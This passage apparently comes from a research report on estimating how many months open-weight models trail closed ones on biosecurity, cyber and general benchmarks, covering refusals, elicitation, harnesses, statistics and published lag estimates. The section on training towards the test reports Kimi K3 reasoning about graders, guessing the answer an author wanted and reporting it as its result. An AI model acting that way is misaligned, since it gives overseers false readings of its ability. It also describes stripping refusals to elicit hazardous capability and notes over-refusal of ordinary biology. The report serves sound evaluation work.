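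The table gives the share of hazardous prompts that some of the models refused. The researchers reran four closed models in July 2026, about two months after their first runs.

| Model | Access | First run | July run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
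| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% | – |

No open-weight model refused even half of the hazardous prompts. Closed models varied widely, and older ones often refused very little. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9 to 12%, compared with roughly 45 to 54% for the Gemini 3 series in the first runs. OpenAI's models also became more cautious between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 generations. If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong, each new generation of closed models loses more points for caution. A chart of scores over time then understates how fast closed models are improving and makes open-weight models appear to catch up faster than they are.

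Models also refuse some ordinary biology requests. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the prompts it should have answered, and most of its mistakes were on borderline topics. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that agents' refusal rates on routine research tasks ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and software set-up. Choosing a less hazardous test therefore reduces refusals but does not eliminate them.

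The July figures show how much difference a change in safeguards after release can make. In the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro itself wrote all of its refusals, but in July almost all of them came from a filter on the interface. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found an even quicker change in Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over roughly a month. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks on the interface. An evaluator who tests closed models through a public service should record the date of every run, because the same test might give a different score a week later.

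Small changes in wording can matter just as much. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, for five of the models on a smaller set of prompts. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points. An evaluator who writes a different system prompt for each model could unintentionally create or remove much of a gap between their scores.

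### Estimating an open-weight model's ceiling

Removing refusals shows what a model can do as it stands, but users can also train an open-weight model further. The relevant score is therefore arguably the best anyone could get from it. Elicitation is the attempt to reach that score through prompting, tools or further training.

The most thorough published attempt is the August 2025 study of gpt-oss, in which OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. OpenAI made a version of its larger open-weight model that no longer refused requests, then trained it further on biology and web browsing. It compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that complied with harmful requests.

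OpenAI used four of its own biology tests: one with long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, a multiple-choice test of unwritten know-how, and two on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The released model scored zero on the written test because it refused every question, but after training it beat the approximate expert score of 20%. It remained below the experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically on that skill.

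The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on the know-how test and lower on the other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often not by much. It matched Kimi K2 on know-how, did slightly better than DeepSeek on one of the protocol tests, and was statistically indistinguishable from the other three open-weight models on the written test. It led clearly only on the other protocol test, where it was already significantly ahead before the extra training.

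SecureBio's results were somewhat different. On average across HPCT, MBCT, World Class Bio and the text-only part of VCT, the trained versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. So by August 2025 the best open-weight model had either caught up with o3 or nearly caught up, depending on which set of tests is used.

OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Having the model answer the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help. Evaluators with less money may therefore get fairly close to the model's maximum performance by using a version that doesn't refuse and has good tools. But this evidence comes from one model that had already been trained extensively, and OpenAI says it used little extra biology data and only basic tools.

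OpenAI removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Its closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability, did not go through the same cut, but the two did about equally well on biology in the study. Halving those datasets seems to have made little difference, though OpenAI thinks that training on the removed documents might still add some capability.

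The study has two weaknesses as a measurement of the gap, and they bias it in opposite directions. OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss. One of them might have scored higher than gpt-oss with that training, which would make the true gap smaller than the measured one. But o3 only had its refusals removed and did not get the extra biology training either, so the gap looks smaller than it would with equal effort on both sides.

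Unequal effort was defensible because OpenAI wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the risk from models that people could already download. The extra training favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that matched it without such training was at least as capable. Researchers should compare models that received equal effort if they want to know when open-weight models reached a level that a closed model once had. To estimate what an attacker could do today, they should use the specially trained version.

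### Tools and test set-up

Giving every model the same tools can still change the size of the gap between open and closed models. *BioStudyBench* (2026) covers 25 tasks drawn from ordinary biomedical studies that appeared after the models' training data ends. Models answered first from prior knowledge alone, then with the studies' data and analysis tools. Four closed models averaged 40% from prior knowledge and 89% with data and tools. Four open-weight models averaged 26% and 70%, so the average gap grew from 14 points to 19.

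But the gap between the best models shrank. Without data, GPT-6 Astra passed 50.7% of the tasks, 24 points more than the best open-weight models. With data and tools, Astra passed 94.7% and GLM-5.3 passed 81.3%, a gap of just over 13 points. Saturation probably explains part of this, since three of the four closed models scored above 93% and had little room to improve. The averages also depend on which models the researchers included. One of the open-weight models was small, and one of the closed models, GPT-6 Luna, did worse with tools than GLM-5.3. The gap between the best models is more relevant than the averages to a question about the frontier.

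Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes a model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. SecureBio computes all the scores on its public dashboard with one pipeline and identical configurations, which prevents an evaluator from giving one model more help. Identical treatment can still favour one model, however. In a harness that suits Claude, a model trained to call tools in another format may make errors and lose marks for reasons unrelated to biology. A user who had downloaded that model would choose a harness that suited it. Ideally, evaluators would publish both a score from a common set-up and the best score they could get from each model with any set-up. If they can produce only one, the score from the common set-up is easier for others to check.

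### Hosted services and downloaded weights

An open-weight model can also score differently depending on where it runs. Beam has 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many evaluators rent access to such models from a hosting company. The host may add its own filter or system prompt. It may also save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which can reduce accuracy. The score then measures the hosted service, and someone running the original weights might get a higher one.

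Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, which they take to mean that the refusals came from something in the service between the user and the model rather than from the model's weights. Outsiders can't confirm this for a closed model because they can't download its weights and rerun the test, as they could with an open-weight model.

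*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the stronger objection that closed services generally disclose too little for any reliable comparison between models. On this view, nobody should accept a claim about a closed model's performance without convincing evidence that the usual sources of error are under control. That standard would rule out a large share of the published comparisons with closed models. It seems too strict for estimating the gap between open and closed models, where the alternative to an imperfect comparison is often a guess. But the objection is a good reason to put more trust in evaluators who know exactly which version they tested, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators of open-weight models can do the equivalent by keeping an unchanged copy of the weights they tested.

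### Training towards the test

If a developer has trained a model on test-like problems, the model's reasoning may show signs of it. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes odd behaviour that may be an example. LatchBio, which builds biology software and benchmarks, examined 2,544 runs by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on tasks in drug development and biological data analysis. In about 61% of the runs, the model's reasoning mentioned a grader, a reference solution or how the test was built. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10 to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

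To find out whether the tests had prompted this, LatchBio compared tasks whose instructions mentioned an evaluation with tasks from which it had removed every such reference. K3 reasoned about being evaluated in 26% of runs with the references and 29% of runs without them. In some runs it guessed which answer the test's author wanted, tried different methods until one gave roughly that answer, and reported it as the result.

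This looks like the effect of heavy training on automatically graded problems, but LatchBio inferred that from K3's behaviour and did not examine the training. The comparison with closed models is also uncertain, because LatchBio searched the reasoning for key phrases and would miss a model that had the same habit but didn't write it down. LatchBio suspects that other models also notice when they are being tested but say so less explicitly. Developers of closed models often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which would make the phrases harder to find.

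The habit did not raise K3's scores on these tests. Runs that mentioned the evaluation tended to score lower and took about four times as long. Thinking about the grader may have distracted the model, or harder tasks may have led to both more speculation and more failures. K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's biology benchmarks, although its coding scores were similar to those of GPT-5.6 and Mythos. An estimate of K3's biology ability based on its coding scores would therefore have been too high.

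A model tuned to tests may do better on familiar question formats than on a real user's problem in hazardous biology. VCT-v2 can help detect this, because a model that relies on shortcuts should score lower on it than on the original VCT. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both. Comparing the two scores for the leading open-weight models would be a good test of whether their VCT results depend on shortcuts.

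### Sampling error

Even after an evaluator has dealt with all of this, chance remains. A test contains only some of the questions that its authors could have written, and another selection would have given a different score. The standard error measures how much:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model answers half of the 101 text-only VCT questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%.

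Published error margins are often much narrower because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. SecureBio ran VCT at least ten times on the GPT-5.5 checkpoint and gives the score a margin of 0.3 points either way, which is too small to include that uncertainty. Refusals add to the uncertainty by reducing the number of questions that count. Opus 4's score on MBCT, for example, rests on fewer than 100 of the test's 200 questions.

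If two models each have a standard error of 5 points and the evaluator treats their scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points (5 × √2). A gap of 10 points could then easily be chance. But the two models answered the same questions, and comparing them question by question makes use of that fact. Here are invented results for 101 questions:

| | Open-weight model right | Open-weight model wrong |
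|---|---|---|
| Closed model right | 40 | 15 |
| Closed model wrong | 5 | 41 |

The closed model gets 55 questions right and the open-weight model 45, a gap of 9.9 points. On 81 of the questions, both models were right or both were wrong. Many of these were probably just easy or hard for everybody, and a test with more easy questions would have raised both scores without changing the gap much. The information about the gap is in the 20 questions on which the models disagreed. If b is the number that only the closed model got right and c the number that only the open-weight model got right, the standard error of the difference is:

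√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

With b = 15, c = 5 and n = 101, the standard error is 4.3 points instead of 7. The gap is then 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the error a lot if they find the same questions hard, but hardly at all if their strengths are unrelated. This requires results for each question, and developers usually publish only the total score. From the two totals alone, for example, the three-point rise on VCT from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra could be due to chance. SecureBio ran both models on the same questions, so it could work out whether the improvement is real.

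## Turning scores into a lag in months

A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on a single date. To convert it into months, an evaluator also needs the dates and scores of earlier closed models, and a rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. Different rules can produce very different lags from the same scores.

Here is an invented history of releases, each on the first of the month, with scores on one test:

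| Model | Access | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed 1 | Closed | January 2025 | 40% |
| Closed 2 | Closed | July 2025 | 50% |
| Open 1 | Open-weight | August 2025 | 43% |
| Closed 3 | Closed | January 2026 | 60% |
| Open 2 | Open-weight | March 2026 | 51% |
| Closed 4 | Closed | July 2026 | 68% |
| Open 3 | Open-weight | November 2026 | 58% |

The closed frontier, F(t), is the best score that any closed model had reached by date t. In this example it starts at 40% and rises to 50%, 60% and 68% as new closed models come out. It never falls, because a new model with a lower score doesn't change the best score so far.

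### Looking back from an open-weight release

The backward-looking lag measures how old an open-weight model's level of performance is on the day the model comes out. For a model with score s and release date d:

lag = d − (first date on which F(t) ≥ s)

Open 1 scored 43%. Closed 2 was the first closed model to reach that level, in July 2025, so Open 1's lag is one month. Open 2 lags by two months and Open 3 by ten.

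The frontier rises in steps, which explains much of why open-weight developers seem to have fallen far behind between March and November. Open 2 beat Closed 2 by one point, so its lag starts at the release of Closed 3. If it had scored 50%, its lag would have started at the release of Closed 2 and been eight months.

One way to reduce this effect is to draw straight lines between the scores of successive closed releases and read the dates off those lines. The three lags then become 5.2, 7.4 and 11.2 months, which increase much more steadily. This assumes that closed models improved smoothly between releases. That may be roughly true inside the companies, but customers couldn't use the intermediate versions.

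The lag also depends on which days the evaluator counts. Open 1 was one month behind at release. Seven months later it was still the best open-weight model, but it was eight months behind. The average lag over every day in that period is about 4.5 months. This daily average seems more informative than the lag on release day, when the lag is smallest.

### Looking forward from a closed release

The forward-looking lag is the time from a closed model's release until the first open-weight model scores at least as high. Open 1 caught up with Closed 1 after seven months, and Open 2 caught up with Closed 2 after eight. As of 1 December 2026, no open-weight model had caught up with Closed 3, released 11 months earlier, or Closed 4, released five months earlier.

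The lag in months is closer to what a government or developer wants to know, which is how long safeguards on a new closed model will matter before people can download something equally capable. Calculating it requires deciding how to treat Closed 3 and Closed 4, which no open-weight model has matched yet. Leaving them out gives an average of 7.5 months and wrongly suggests that open-weight models always catch up within eight months, when Closed 3 has already gone unmatched for longer than that.

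Dropping closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet removes long waits more often than short ones. It also creates a false trend of open-weight models catching up faster over time, because a closed model released six months ago can only have a completed wait of six months or less.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They keep those patients in the analysis as unfinished cases, and the same method works here. Closed 4 has been out for only five months, so it drops out of the count before the seven-month mark. At seven months, one of the three closed models still in the count was matched, so two thirds remained unmatched. At eight months, one of the remaining two was matched, which leaves one third. The median wait is therefore eight months, and about a third of waits are longer, though the data can't show by how much.

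A cruder method divides the total waiting time, including waits that haven't ended, by the number of matches. That gives 31 ÷ 2, or 15.5 months. It assumes that a match is equally likely in every month, which is doubtful because open-weight models rarely match a new closed model in its first few weeks. With only two matches, both methods are very imprecise. The waits also aren't independent, since one very good open-weight release could end several at once.

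Measuring the wait from a frontier model's release until an open-weight model matches it also requires a definition of a match. The research company SemiAnalysis counts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, as the model that matched GPT-4o, released that May, which gives a wait of about seven months. The two models' composite scores were 1.4 points apart, so a stricter definition could have given a longer wait.

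### Building a capability index

Both definitions need a test that every model has taken and on which the best models still score differently. In practice, evaluators give different models different tests, and the tests saturate as the best models approach the maximum score. A capability index addresses both problems by estimating one number per model from many benchmarks. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams.

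Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index that Epoch AI publishes. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope_b × (ability_m − difficulty_b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, while WeirdML stays useful for longer as models improve.

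The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at the start, so a program guesses a value for each, calculates the scores those values imply, and adjusts the values until the implied scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. This works despite the missing scores because some models took several benchmarks. If the same models score 80% on one test and 30% on another, the second test must be harder, and the program can allow for that when it compares a model that took only the first with one that took only the second.

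The fit determines only relative positions, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, an ECI value means nothing by itself, but a 10-point difference should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

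Scores also shift when Epoch adds new data, so both scores in a comparison have to come from the same edition of its table. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October 2025 table and 147 in the May 2026 one, while DeepSeek's R1-0528 went from 139.6 to 142.2. The gap between them barely changed, from 4.5 points to 5.1, but taking o3's score from the newer table and R1-0528's from the older one would give a gap of 7.6.

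According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch also now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range carry little information about ability, for the same reason that saturated tests do.

Reducing a model to one number simplifies a lot, but it works better than one might expect. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' fit explained about 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions tend to reflect developers' priorities. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model trained without virology papers would presumably be another exception, but its ECI alone would not show this.

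### An index for biology

SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated by the same method as the ECI. It combines several biosecurity benchmarks that test skills from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. The index is much closer than the ECI to the capability that matters here, but using it to measure a lag has some difficulties.

The most serious problem is that refusals lower a model's score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because of refusals. As on single tests, this probably makes the lag look too short, so an evaluator would need to refit the index with scores corrected for refusals, or with scores from versions that don't refuse.

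An index built on a few tests also depends heavily on which tests they are. One odd result makes little difference in an index of 41 benchmarks, but it is a fifth of the evidence in an index of five. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight without adding any information. VCT, VCT-v2, MBCT and HPCT have much in common, so an index that included all four would partly measure how well models pick out true statements.

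The fit is also less reliable for new, difficult tests. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the fit doesn't show whether a test is hard or extremely hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Better scores later correct this, but the correction changes the early index values.

Having few open-weight models in the data causes errors in the other direction. If the best one is missing, the lag is calculated from a weaker model and comes out too long. Epoch AI has had this problem even with general benchmarks. In October 2025 it had too few results to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, and it warned that it was probably overstating the current gap. The May 2026 table has no value for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April. Far fewer organisations run hazardous biology tests, so missing scores are likely to be more common there.

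### How eight points became four months

The best-known lag estimate of 2026 comes from the ECI. In May, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 ECI points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These two numbers seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or by about 15 a year since April 2024. At those rates, gaining 8 points takes 6.4 to 6.9 months.

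Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defined a match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it drew random samples from its benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and refitted the index to each sample. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it ranked above the earlier frontier model in at least 5% of the samples.

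An open-weight model that loses in 94% of the samples therefore still counts as a match. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. The lenient rule shortens the lag by two months, which at the frontier's rate of improvement is equivalent to adding a little over 2 points to the open-weight model's score.

The small remaining difference could come from rounding and from the frontier rising in steps. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). That was eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro. A straight line between those two closed models reaches 151.6 in late September, nearly seven months before K2.6. Even on the stricter rule, Epoch's method starts the count when the frontier moves past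 the open-weight model's score, so it counts K2.6's lag only from November.

Over several years the steps would tend to average out, but Epoch's window covered less than five months and only a few open-weight records. The score gap also changed abruptly. K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the day it came out, and 7.8 points behind the frontier three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

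Six months seems the better headline figure for how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, because failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equal. Stephen Turner, in his newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, calls the 5% rule a "generous definition" of catching up and thinks four months is probably too low. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their strongest models. The gap could also be smaller if DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is missing from the comparison, turned out to be better than K2.6.

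The lenient rule would be a bigger problem in biology. With less data, it is harder to show that one model is significantly better than another, so more models count as having caught up. An evaluator who applied Epoch's rule to an index of a few biology tests could find a very short lag because the scores were imprecise.

In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounded the lag down to three months in its headline, and put the score gap at 7 points. It again treated differences that were not significant as matches, so it counted DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

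The October method differed by leaving out scores that no open-weight model had reached. Epoch plotted the open-weight and closed records as two lines and averaged the horizontal distance between them at each score where both lines existed, so waits that had not yet ended were not counted. On the October scores, o3 was 4.5 points ahead of the best open-weight model after six months on the market. Unless that difference fell within the margin of error, the average left out a wait much longer than the average itself.

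The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that the gap widened, because the methods differ and four months is well inside the earlier interval. The gap also varied a lot around its long-run average. In the summer of 2024, Epoch rated Llama 3.1-405B on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap opened again when OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

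### What a scoring error is worth in months

An evaluator who knows how fast the frontier is moving can convert any error in a score gap into an error in the lag:

error in months = 12 × error in points ÷ frontier's rise in points per year

The table shows how many months a 5-point error adds up to at several rates of progress. The ECI and VCT use different units, so the rows show the effect of the rate and are not a comparison of the two measures.

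| Measure and period | Rise per year | 5 points in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, models without extended reasoning | 6 | 10.0 |
| VCT, o3 to the GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| ECI frontier since September 2024 | 14 | 4.3 |
| VCT, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint to GPT-6.2 Astra | about 15 | about 4 |

The same scoring error shifts the estimated lag by more than twice as many months when the frontier advances slowly as when it advances quickly. A 5-point error is common, since the choice of questions alone can produce one on the text-only part of VCT. Even Epoch, which uses dozens of benchmarks, gives its 8-point gap a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of 6 to 9.4 months.

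The speed of the frontier's rise is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it with a 95% interval of about 20% either way, which adds more than a month of uncertainty in each direction to a lag of six or seven months.

Converting a score gap into months also requires choosing a rate of progress, and the latest rate is often the wrong one. The lag depends on how fast the closed frontier moved between the date it passed the open-weight model's score and today. Suppose an open-weight model scores 48% on VCT. OpenAI's models passed that level somewhere between o3 and GPT-5.5, when scores were rising by about 8 points a year. At that rate, an error of a point or two in the open-weight score moves the matching date by about six weeks per point, however quickly closed models have improved since.

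## What the published measurements show

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hazardous biology. Several groups have compared the two in this area, but their results are old, lack scores or measure something other than capability. Better measurements exist for cybersecurity, general ability and ordinary biology research, where the estimated lag ranges from almost nothing to ten months.

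### Hazardous biology

The most careful comparison is still OpenAI's study of gpt-oss from August 2025. Four months after o3's release, a specially trained version of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. o3 scored higher on most of OpenAI's own tests, so by that measure the lag was at least four months. Open-weight and frontier developers have both released several generations of models since then.

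In August 2026 SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GPT-5.5 came out less than two months before GLM-5.2, so the lag depends on how much lower GLM-5.2 scored, but the article gives no scores.

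Refusals may also have affected the comparison. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark. If Opus 4.7 also refused biology tasks and SaferAI counted the refusals as wrong answers, GLM-5.2 would appear closer to Opus 4.7 in capability than it is.

Guerra's remark that open-weight models were "quite comparable" to frontier models is even harder to use, because the RAND interview doesn't include model names, tests or scores. Someone worried about misuse might reasonably call two models comparable when one is six months behind the other. Her remark is evidence against a very large gap, but it doesn't show whether the lag is two months or eight.

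The biology test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measures safeguards rather than capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked several models sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct.

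SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models "around 4 months" ahead of open-weight ones. The figure is almost certainly Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, which Edwards and Emberson (2026) had published in May in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The figure is not a biology measurement, since BioTIER measures refusals and SecureBio's article gives no capability scores to support it.

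SecureBio's own tests could settle the matter, but its detailed 2026 reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra cover only closed models. Some open-weight scores have come from developers instead. For example, the technical report on Beam lists a score of 52% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, apparently on the text-only part of VCT. To calculate a lag from that score, an evaluator would need results on the same 101 questions for the closed models released since o3.

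### Ordinary biology research

Two recent benchmarks test whether models can do routine biological data analysis. They involve no hazardous material, but they measure biology skills more directly than a general index does.

Each of the 25 tasks in *BioStudyBench* gives the model the research question from a paper that first appeared between July and September 2026, recently enough that memorised answers should matter little. The model then has up to 90 minutes per run to find, download and analyse public data. It usually passes if its main estimate falls within the original paper's 95% confidence interval. For findings that the paper reports only as an association, it has to get the direction and statistical significance right.

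With data and tools, GLM-5.3 scored 81.3%, 13 points below the best closed models, but that gap is only about three tasks. The choice of tasks alone gives its score a standard error of up to 8 points. The comparison also leaves out Moonshot's Kimi models, so the true gap between open-weight and closed models could be smaller.

The larger gap on prior knowledge alone may arise partly because the closed models knew about more recent research. Their training data ends between March and June 2026, while the open-weight models' ends between September 2025 and January 2026. On the other hand, the benchmark's designers screened out findings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol could predict from the question alone, which probably lowered the scores of its close relatives, including GPT-6 Astra.

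None of these scores gives a lag in months. The comparison includes only recent closed models, so it doesn't show when a closed model first reached GLM-5.3's level. Running a few older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, on the same tasks would provide the missing dates.

The second benchmark, BioMysteryBench, comes from Anthropic. Its tasks use real biological data with the identifying labels removed, and the model has to work out what is missing, for example which genes the experimenters had switched off. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard updated on 5 November, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 81.1% and Kimi K3.1 Pro seventh with 75.6%. The numbers of failed attempts imply 90 tasks with three attempts at each, so the 5.5-point gap is about five tasks.

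The leaderboard includes some older models, so it allows a rough estimate of the lag. Claude Opus 5, from July, appears to be the oldest closed model on it that beat K3.1 Pro. The weights of K3.1 Pro are due by 4 November, so the lag is between three and four months. The same calculation gives a lag of about zero for the earlier Kimi K3, which scored 72.6%, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 71.1%. Its weights were due at the end of July, days after Opus 5 came out.

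Both lags are probably underestimated. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which lowers the scores of closed models with strict biology filters. The leaderboard also has no Mythos or Fable models. If Fable 5, which came out in June, would have beaten K3.1 Pro, the lag would be about five months.

LatchBio's results suggest a longer lag. They put K3 about level with Opus 4.6 in biology, and Opus 4.6 dates from February, between five and six months before K3's weights were due. K3 therefore appears to be level with the frontier on one set of ordinary biology tasks and nearly half a year behind on another.

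The ranking of the models and the gaps between them change from test to test. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for first place on BioStudyBench but finished behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on BioMysteryBench. GPT-6 Astra beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 19 points on BioStudyBench and by 11 on BioMysteryBench.

### Cybersecurity and general ability

Cybersecurity has much better measurements. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

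AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, where they had to carry out a long attack without help. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. This is where the headline range of four to seven months comes from. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model even when it came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro was thus at least seven months behind on this test.

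AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber seems to have narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in June came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements AISI had ever seen. These results don't show how quickly open-weight models would match those improvements.

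*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Both models can build complete cyber exploits on their own, so they pass the same threshold, but they wouldn't necessarily score equally, and the comparison comes from a competitor. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber benchmarks. Tom's Hardware seems to have cited this figure for GLM-5.3. If so, the figure it cited describes cyber ability, not general ability.

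Two other estimates of the cyber lag fall in the same range. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

CAISI also combined tests of cyber, software, science and mathematics into a general measure, using a statistical method similar to Epoch's. On that measure, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it six months behind. In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, gives much shorter lags, at 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

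The widest comparison is *How far behind are open models*, which uses 17 benchmarks. It sets score thresholds on each one, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. Across about 110 such intervals, open-weight models lagged by 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public questions. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

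The table puts the biology results first. A dash means that the published summary does not say how the evaluator treated refusals.

| Evaluator and date | Open-weight models | Tests | Refusals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | gpt-oss with extra training | SecureBio's written biology tests | Removed from gpt-oss and o3 | About 4 months |
| SaferAI, August 2026, in The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | Unnamed biology tasks | GLM-5.2 refused none | "A few months" |
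| RAND, October 2026 | Several, unnamed | Unnamed | – | "Quite comparable" |
| *BioStudyBench*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and three others | 25 ordinary biomedical studies | Runs without an answer fail | 13 points between the best models |
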